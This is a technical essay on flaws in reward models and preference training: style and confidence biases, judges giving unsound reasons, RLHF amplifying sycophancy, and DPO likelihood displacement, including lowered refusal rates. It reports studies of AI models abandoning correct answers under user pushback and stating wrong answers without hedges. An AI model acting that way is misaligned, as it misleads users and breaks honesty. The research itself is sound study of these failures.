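RM-Bench is a reward model test that separates style from correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites each response so that it exists in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" comparisons, and the correct response does in the three "Easy" ones. A reward model that responded only to content would do equally well on both sets.

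Many do far worse on Hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, gives scores of 92.2% on Easy and 47.8% on Hard for an older model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models and found an average of 52.5% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. They also built a test from human votes in which style favors the response that people did not prefer. The reward models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time on this test. This agreement rate doesn't measure correctness, but it suggests that reward models can rely on style more than people do.

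*Judging the Judges* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by presenting the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Across 30 pairs, four of the five language-model judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but most of the gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

Reward models also give higher scores to confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added an expression of doubt before otherwise unchanged correct answers. This made five reward models 22.6% less accurate, on average, at preferring the correct answer to an incorrect one. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one. A model trained on such rewards has an incentive to sound sure whether or not it is right.

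### The right winner for the wrong reason

A judge can agree with the labels and still be responding to style, because good responses are often well presented too. Lai and colleagues, whose six-judge experiment produced the AIME and LiveCodeBench losses described earlier, measured how often this happens. When a judge picked the labelled winner, they checked whether its stated reasons matched a reference explanation. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic response, but gives its easy-to-scan bulleted list as the reason.

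These are the results on HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons with written comments from human annotators:

| Judge | Picked the labelled winner | Unsound reasons, among those verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| GenRM-RLVR-14B | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| GenRM-R-Align-14B | 76.3% | 29.2% |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same label accuracy, the usual measure of a judge, but of the two, only RRM-32B led to the collapse described earlier.

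The last two judges in the table were trained from Qwen3-14B on a mix of general preferences, about 10,000 maths pairs and 8,000 code pairs. GenRM-RLVR-14B was rewarded only for its verdicts. It picked the labelled winner slightly more often than Qwen3-14B but also gave unsound reasons more often. The reward for GenRM-R-Align-14B also depended on its reasons, which another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked. Its rate of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%.

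Lai and colleagues also looked at which measure of a judge best predicts the quality of the model trained with it. Their reason-aware score is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks the right winner for sound reasons. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated at 0.95 with the trained model's average over eight tests, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the correlations appear to rest on only seven judges and RRM-32B has a large influence on them. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for the reason-aware score and 0.81 for label accuracy, so label accuracy also predicts the outcome fairly well. That outcome is an average that includes chat tests. On the four checkable tests alone, the correlations for those six judges are 0.56 and 0.44, and six judges are too few to establish a difference. The experiment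 gives good grounds for distrusting a judge like RRM-32B, but little evidence that the soundness of a judge's reasons predicts maths and code accuracy in general.

The method for measuring reasons also has weaknesses. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Human annotators checked 53 of its decisions and mostly agreed, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. A response may also be preferable for several good reasons, and the reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

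### Training amplifies what goes with the label

The second premise has a precise form. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that at the optimum of the RLHF objective, the trait's frequency changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

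The trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance on the right is positive, meaning that responses with the trait tend to earn high rewards. This can happen even if nobody intends to reward the trait. In the worked example, with correctness as the trait, the right side equals −0.43, which is the fall in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.17.

Their experiments concern sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, which contained a question and a mistaken suggestion from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses increased agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the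 rest. A reward model can thus make a language model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a substantial minority.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect of style in actual training. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with rewards from RM-Mistral-7B, which scores 44.6% on RM-Bench Hard. Average response length rose from 274 to 331 words, and an independent judge's measure of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The judge's quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. When they edited the reward model to depend less on style and repeated the training, responses averaged 285 words and the quality rating reached 4.53.

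A trait can spread through preference training even if no judge ever responded to it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a relative of the reasoning model that gained accuracy from DPO. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand for a correction. After SFT, the model abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers. This rose to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the RLVR stage that followed.

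The preference pairs contained almost nothing about giving in to users. Of roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 had a user correcting a fact, and in those both the chosen and rejected responses complied. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

The effect came mostly from the pairs in which Qwen3 32B had written the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Under the same objections, the larger model abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%. After DPO on these pairs alone, the Olmo model abandoned 38.1%, according to the study's detailed results (its main text says 35%). When the chosen and rejected labels were swapped, it abandoned 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different combinations of chosen and rejected writers, the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the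 variation in the trained model's rate. Removing 60,000 suspect pairs did not help. DPO seems to have picked up a general difference between the writers that shows up slightly in many pairs.

Reversing the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on the full multiple-choice test from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the grader could no longer read many of its answers. Reversal therefore does not solve the problem. With the original labels, accuracy before any objection rose slightly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

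The doubling depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO left that rate about the same. Several of the 11 objections also include an instruction to correct the answer, so part of the increase may come from the model following instructions. DPO also does not always make a model give in more often. For Tülu 3, an earlier 8-billion-parameter model with preference pairs from a wide mix of writers, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

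### When style and correctness conflict

The worked example left out a third kind of response, a polished solution with the right answer, which would earn 1.8. Suppose the reference model gives this solution with probability 0.01, the plain right one with probability 0.59 and the polished wrong one with probability 0.40. At the same penalty, the optimum gives a right answer 98.7% of the time. The judge still gives polish more weight than correctness, but training on its scores now greatly improves accuracy, because the highest-scoring solution is both polished and right.

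So a bias towards style isn't enough to lower accuracy. This may help explain why RLHF on general-purpose prompts could accompany gains in maths and code for Llama-Nemotron Super. On an easy problem, a good model can usually write up the right answer well, so it doesn't have to trade correctness for style. On a hard problem, it may not be able to write a solution that is both correct and polished. Real training is also less thorough than the formula, since it can reinforce only the responses it samples, and a solution with a probability of 1% may seldom be sampled.

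The conflict is more serious if judges dislike habits that lead to right answers. Backtracking, in which a model reconsiders a step and tries another route, is plausibly one such habit. It makes a solution longer and untidier, and on most problems it is unnecessary. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) compares two correct solutions to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct solution in a substantial majority of cases.

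Each of those verdicts is reasonable, because both solutions were correct and one was easier to read. Across many problems, though, training on them would discourage backtracking, which sometimes fixes a solution that is going wrong. The experiment is small and didn't separate backtracking from length. Its result also matters less for models that reason before they respond, if the judge sees only the final response.

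### Why perfect rankings can fall short

Zhao and colleagues argue that preference training has a more basic problem than biased judges. They show that it can produce poor results even with unlimited, error-free labels collected during training, because a ranking records which response is better but not by how much.

In this model of training, a language model already has a fixed set $\mathcal{S}$ of methods for producing responses, and training changes only which method it applies to each query. The language model can't distinguish between all queries, so it has to treat many of them alike. Each method has a true value, or utility, on each query, and a label shows which of two methods has the higher utility on a given query.

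This resembles an election. The queries are the voters and the methods are the candidates, and each query ranks the methods by how well they work on it. Queries that the model treats alike form an electoral district, which must choose a single method. The example below puts numbers into one from the paper, with three queries that the model can't tell apart:

| Method | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Points from rankings |
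|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

The points follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. The direct method wins, although the careful method has the highest total value, because rankings don't record margins. The careful method loses narrowly to the direct method on two queries and beats it by a wide margin on the third. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking is often in the same position as the careful method.

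Their main theorem extends this beyond RLHF. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, there is some set of utilities for which

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best model that training could reach}}{\text{average value of the model that training produces}}\;\ge\;\Omega\big(\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}\big).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times", so the possible shortfall grows with the square root of the number of methods. The theorem assumes that queries far outnumber both the methods and the internal categories used to sort them. It would not apply to a model that could identify the best method for each query separately.

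This worst-case result proves that a bad set of utilities exists, but not that maths accuracy is one. If only correctness has value, rankings that record ties lose no information, because a preference always means a utility difference of exactly one and a tie means no difference. The theorem is a concern mainly where labels mix correctness with finer judgements of quality, as chat preferences do.

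One objection is that real labels are noisy, and the noise carries information about margins. If annotators choose one response 55% of the time and another 95% of the time, the second presumably wins by a larger margin. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, this information is enough to recover the utilities. Zhao and colleagues reply that recovering them requires knowing how the noise depends on the margin, which nobody can verify. They prove that under a different rule, where the chance of winning is proportional to utility itself, the possible shortfall is even larger, growing with $|\mathcal{S}|$ rather than its square root. Adding a few numerical scores helps much more, since a number of scores proportional to $\log^2|\mathcal{S}|$ is enough to limit the shortfall to a constant factor.

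### What better judges would change

The natural reply to most of this evidence is that judges are improving. In the worked example, a modest increase in the judge's reward for correctness, from 0.8 to 1.2, raises the probability of the right solution at the optimum from 0.17 to 0.92.

Some judges have already improved by more than that. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* has only eight billion parameters and scores 93.5% on RM-Bench Hard, while the best older reward model in the comparison scores 62.8%. Its developers had people label pairs with the help of search engines and strong language models, then used those labels to guide automatic labelling of many more pairs. On JudgeBench, the model picks the correct response in 89.3% of maths pairs and 85.7% of coding pairs. Judges' reasons are improving too. Lai and colleagues found unsound reasons in only 11.7% of GPT-5's correct HelpSteer3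 verdicts with reasoning on.

But correcting one bias can introduce another. Fein and colleagues tested reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, by having each choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. They then made the correct solution wordier without changing its answer. An older model became more likely to choose the correct solution, but several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, became less likely to choose it. Some of these newer models preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one.

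An unbiased judge would not fix the ranking problem, because the missing margins are not errors. It might not have prevented the sycophancy in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct either. The responses labeled as better mostly were better, but the sycophancy came with the stronger model that wrote them. Blank and colleagues found that larger, more capable models often give in to users more. Drawing the chosen responses from many models reduced the effect. DPO on the half of the Olmo pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of 23 models produced a sycophancy rate of 21.1%. That was well below the 38.1% produced by pairs from one strong model and one weak one, but above the starting rate of 12.5%.

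## How the correct solution can lose probability while the loss improves

In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B-SFT collapsed even though it trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, so better judges could not have prevented the collapse. The DPO loss may be one cause, because it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the correct solutions.

### A wider margin with both probabilities down

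Suppose a correct solution has a log-probability of −100 before training, and the incorrect solution paired with it has −105. After training, they have −110 and −135. The incorrect solution's log-probability has fallen by 20 more than the correct one's, so the margin is 20 and the loss is much lower than at the start. But the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the correct solution.

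Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the chosen responses before and after training. It has occurred if training lowered the preference loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and yet

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{init}}(y^+\mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before training and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ the model after it. They also use the term for a single pair whose chosen response loses probability.

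Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as a reworded correct solution to a maths problem, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, such as a wrong solution.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected solutions, so it stays the same if both probabilities shrink by the same factor. For a prompt with one training pair, probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen solution and 0.1 for the rejected one give the same loss as 0.004 and 0.001, but all other responses together have 50% of the probability in the first case and 99.5% in the second. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it after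 the probabilities of all the training responses to a prompt shrink by the same factor and the freed probability goes to any other responses.

Displacement is common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it and reports that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tend to fall towards zero. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both fall when Pythia-410M, a small open model, is trained on human preferences between chat responses. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that the average probability of chosen responses also fell on prompts held out of training, so the effect isn't confined to the training pairs.

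The loss can improve whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls, so the loss alone doesn't explain why it falls. DPO's gradient includes a term that raises this probability, so when it falls, some other effect must outweigh that term.

### Three answers and one hidden vector

To score each possible next token, a language model first condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a stored output vector $w_z$, and its score is the inner product $\langle w_z,h\rangle$, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results.

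Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long, and the hidden vector is (0.969, 0.511). The right answer has the output vector (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 0.969 + 1 × 0.511 = 2.449. In the training pair, the right answer is the chosen response and one wrong answer is the rejected response. The other wrong answer is not in the pair.

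DPO widens the log-ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's. That log-ratio is the difference between their scores, $\langle w_{y^+}-w_{y^-},\,h\rangle$, so moving $h$ in the direction $w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}$ widens it fastest. Here the direction is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). Half a unit along it takes the hidden vector to (0.969, 1.011):

| Answer | Output vector | Score | Probability |
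|---|---|---|---|
| Right (chosen) | (2, 1) | 2.449 → 2.949 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
| Wrong (rejected) | (2, 0) | 1.938 → 1.938 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| Wrong (not in the pair) | (0, 3) | 1.533 → 3.033 | 0.20 → 0.44 |

The log-ratio of chosen to rejected rises from 0.51 to 1.01, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. But the model's most likely answer was right before the step and is wrong after it. A second step of the same size in the same direction would lower the probability of the right answer to 0.24 and raise that of the wrong answer outside the pair to 0.71, while the loss continued to fall.

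The reason is in the second column. The right answer and the rejected one have the same first entry, which cancels when one subtracts their vectors. All that remains is the second entry, and the answer outside the pair has three times as much of that as the right answer does. For a small step in the direction $d=w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}$, the log-probability of any answer $z$ changes at the rate

$$\langle w_z,d\rangle-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x)\,\langle w_v,d\rangle.$$

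An answer therefore gains probability only if its score rises faster than the scores do on average, with each answer weighted by its probability. At the start, the right answer's score rises by 1 per unit of movement and the average rise is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so the right answer slowly loses probability. By the end of the half unit, the average rise is 1.74 per unit, and the right answer is losing probability much faster.

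Now suppose each answer had its own score, which training could adjust without changing the others. Raising the right answer's score by half a unit and lowering the rejected one's by the same amount would increase the right answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.68. That widens the log-ratio twice as much as the step in the table does. Adjustments half as large would give the same margin as in the table and still raise the right answer's probability to 0.60. The pair, the labels and the loss are the same in both cases, so the harm comes from the shared hidden vector.

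Real training also changes the output vectors, which the table leaves out. DPO adds a multiple of $h$ to the right answer's output vector and subtracts it from the rejected one's, which works just like adjusting separate scores. With equal step sizes, the output-vector changes in this example would raise the right answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.96, while the hidden-vector change would lower it at a rate of 0.10, so it would rise overall. A shared representation can therefore lower the right answer's probability, but it doesn't always do so. In a real model, all the layers below the output act through the hidden vector, so training can change it through far more parameters.

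### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models with almost nothing else going on. They used prompts that state an opinion and ask the model whether it agrees, to be answered in one token. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair, such as "Yes" over "No". The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

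| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens with notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
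| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The most dramatic drop, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, is benign because the probability moved to versions of "yes" with a lowercase letter or a leading space, which most verifiers would accept. The catastrophic cases occur when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

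Their theory explains this much as the three-answer example does. For one-token responses, the chosen token's log-probability falls more steeply the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle w_{y^+},w_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle w_z,\;w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}\rangle.$$

The inner product on the left is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The sum measures how far the output vectors of other tokens, especially likely ones, point in the direction training moves the hidden vector. Output vectors partly encode meaning, so "No" and "Never" presumably share a large component that represents a negative answer. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that component, and the remainder can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning. In the three-answer example, the difference (0, 1) has a component of 0.45 along the right answer's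 output vector and 0.89 perpendicular to it. Razin and colleagues often found a relatively large perpendicular component in the real models too.

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. The one-word experiments show that none of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, and also in models without the SFT stage. It also occurred with IPO, a related preference loss. But experiments this small can't establish how much of the displacement in ordinary training has the same cause.

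### From single words to whole responses

A longer response has a hidden vector for every token, computed from the prompt and the text before that token. To analyse this case, Razin and colleagues treat each hidden vector as something that training can adjust directly, a common simplification in this kind of theory. They find that the fate of the chosen response depends on the inner products between its hidden vectors and those of the rejected response, in addition to the output vectors. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which in practice is mostly positive. Setting all the coefficients to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

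$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2.$$

The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. For example, if the chosen response's hidden vectors add up to (3, 4) and the rejected response's to (−4, 3), the sums are at right angles and the score is 0 − 25 = −25. If the rejected response's sum is instead (6, 8), which points the same way and is twice as long, the score is 50 − 25 = 25. A higher score predicts more displacement.

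They tested the prediction on two chat preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, with the same three models. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking and ran DPO on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, the sets' order by CHES score exactly matched their order by displacement for every model. Training on the highest-scoring pairs severely reduced the probability of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden vectors.

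The score depends partly on length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors from different UltraFeedback responses are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer.

Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is trained to refuse them. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own full-length responses to unsafe requests, in which a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%. Most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring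 "No" to "Never", and some of the lost probability went to compliant responses. Pairs with two responses of the same type also tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the problem without reference to hidden or output vectors. Let $g^+=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let $g^-$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change by

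$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin. Each change includes the other response's gradient, and Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. If the two gradients were at right angles, the inner product would be zero, the chosen response would rise and the rejected one would fall. The more the gradients overlap, the more the push against the rejected response also pushes against the chosen one.

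Subtracting one change from the other gives $C\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore widens the margin or leaves it unchanged, whatever happens to the two probabilities separately. There are three possible outcomes:

| Size of $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | rises | falls |
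| Between them, with $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ larger | falls | falls further |
| Between them, with $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ larger | rises further | rises |

The three-answer example belongs in the middle row. If we count only changes to the hidden vector, $g^+$ is (0.4, −0.1) and $g^-$ is (0.4, −1.1). Their inner product, 0.27, lies between their squared lengths, 0.17 and 1.37. The chosen answer therefore changes at a rate of 0.17 − 0.27 = −0.10, as before, and the rejected one at 0.27 − 1.37 = −1.10.

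In their experiments, the rejected response often had the longer gradient, which makes the two log-probabilities more likely to fall together than to rise together. Both fell when they used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on human preferences between summaries. Yang and colleagues measured the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients on UltraFeedback, using a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT, and found it positive in 71.4% of test pairs. A positive inner product weakens the upward push on the chosen response, but reverses it only where the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$.

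Yuan and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict the one-word experiments. If the responses are single tokens and the model starts with its probability spread evenly over some set of tokens, the gradients have a negative inner product and the chosen token must gain probability. But their proof freezes the hidden vector and trains only the output vectors, so each token in effect has its own score. Razin and colleagues let the hidden vector change too, and the chosen token's probability fell.

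For longer responses, Yuan and colleagues work out which tokens lose. They consider two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle, and they assume that the text after it is at least as predictable following the chosen token as following the rejected one. After one DPO step:

- tokens before the difference keep their probability, because the pushes from the two responses cancel exactly
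- the chosen token at the difference gains
- the shared tokens after the difference lose.

A longer shared ending therefore makes the chosen response lose more log-probability in total. Suppose the two candidates for the differing token are equally likely, so the chosen one gains 1 unit of log-probability, where the unit is the step size. Suppose also that each later token has probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one, and that only one other token is possible at each position. Each later token in the chosen response then loses 0.04 units. With more than 25 later tokens, these losses outweigh the gain, and the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely even though the model has learned to favor the chosen token where the two responses differ.

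They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. It lost probability when both responses ended in "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two responses pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, but were almost identical at some of the shared words.

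### What win rates would predict

Kim and colleagues give a condition for when a response should gain probability. Take all the responses $\tilde y$ that compete with $y$ in the training data, and call this set $C_y$. The response's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The current model also implies a win rate, through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\frac{1}{|C_y|}\sum_{\tilde y\in C_y}\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right).$$

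According to their theorem, a step of DPO raises the probability of $y$ if its true win rate exceeds the implied one, and lowers it if the true win rate is smaller. For example, suppose a chat response wins three of its five comparisons, a true win rate of 60%. The implied rate is 50% at the start of training, when all margins are zero, so DPO raises the response's probability at first. With $\beta=0.1$, the implied rate passes 60% once the response leads its competitors by a margin of about 4, and from then on DPO lowers its probability, even though it wins most of its comparisons.

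This can't explain displacement in pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A correct solution wins every comparison with an incorrect one, so its true win rate is 100%, while the implied rate is always below 100%. Under this condition, the correct solution should gain probability at every step.

The condition fails in practice because the proof again assumes separate scores. It includes the effect of a response's gradient on that response's own probability but ignores the effect of every other response's gradient. Kim and colleagues recognise this limitation and test it with 64 prompts, each with a chosen response, a rejected response, an unrelated third response and a light paraphrase of the chosen one. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response had gained probability, the rejected one had lost probability and the unrelated one had barely changed. The paraphrase had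 also gained probability, although it was not in the pair. After one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses had lost probability, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to spillover between responses with similar meanings.

This evidence suggests that displacement can come from interference between pairs that would each be harmless alone. The one-word experiments show that a single pair can also cause it, at least when training on that pair continues for many steps.

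### Why correctness pairs are exposed

Correctness pairs look like ideal training data because the labels are clear. The two solutions, however, often have nearly everything in common. Here are two endings to the cookie problem:

- Four batches of 24 make 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
- Four batches of 12 make 48, and 48 ÷ 16 = 3.

The two solutions use the same wording and order of operations and differ only in their numbers. If both come from the same model, as they usually do, they probably also have similar hidden vectors. The numbers correspond to the words "Positive" and "Negative" in the GPT-2 experiment, and the rest is shared text that can lose probability.

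*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports evidence of this overlap. In one comparison, SFT on the chosen solutions alone also raised the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions, almost to the level of the chosen ones. If raising the probability of correct solutions also raises that of incorrect ones, then lowering the probability of incorrect solutions should also pull down that of correct ones.

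Overlap in wording predicts the risk only roughly, though. Edit distance failed to predict displacement on chat data, and two solutions with few words in common may still have similar hidden vectors. The position of the error should matter too. If a solution goes wrong only in its last token, no shared text follows the error, so the drop in probability that Yuan and colleagues describe for later tokens can't occur.

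Displacement may also do more harm in maths than in chat. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that only a few responses to a maths problem are correct, so displaced probability can easily do harm. Whether there are only a few depends on whether rewordings of the same solution count as separate responses, but a chat response that loses probability does have many more acceptable substitutes.

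### The evidence from maths

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on one-word answers, chat responses and refusals, and Yuan and colleagues tested theirs on summaries and tweets. Applying either theory to maths solutions is an inference, but researchers have directly measured correct solutions losing probability under DPO.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports that the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during plain DPO training on GSM8K problems. It fell more if the model had already been trained on those same solutions with SFT. Adding a loss term that increases the likelihood of the chosen solutions stopped the fall and gave higher test accuracy.

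Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, counted how often each outcome of gradient entanglement occurred. They trained reasoning models on maths problems, using preference pairs designed to shorten the reasoning. The chosen solution was short and correct, and the rejected one was longer and either correct or incorrect. Of 1,000 pairs under DPO, both log-probabilities fell in 75.4% and both rose in 21.2%. The chosen solution's log-probability rose while the rejected one's fell, as intended, in only 3.4%.

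These proportions probably overstate the risk for ordinary correctness pairs. Many of Pan and colleagues' pairs contain two correct solutions, so training on them resembles training a model to prefer one refusal to another. The rejected solution is also always longer, which tends to raise the CHES score.

Accuracy also fell when they ran plain DPO on one such set of pairs. A seven-billion-parameter model dropped from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of about one problem, from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH500, and from 31.3% to 17.0% on LiveCodeBench. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the declines on both maths tests, which supports displacement as a cause there. The coding result is harder to interpret because the model's correct solutions also shrank to half their previous length, and learning to stop reasoning early could by itself reduce accuracy that much.

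The problem occurs not only in DPO but also in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLVR. GRPO samples several solutions to a problem, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct solutions under GRPO often gain very little probability and sometimes lose some, an effect it calls lazy likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on 40 MATH questions that compared standard GRPO with a version that ignored incorrect solutions. Training on the incorrect solutions hindered learning of the correct ones.

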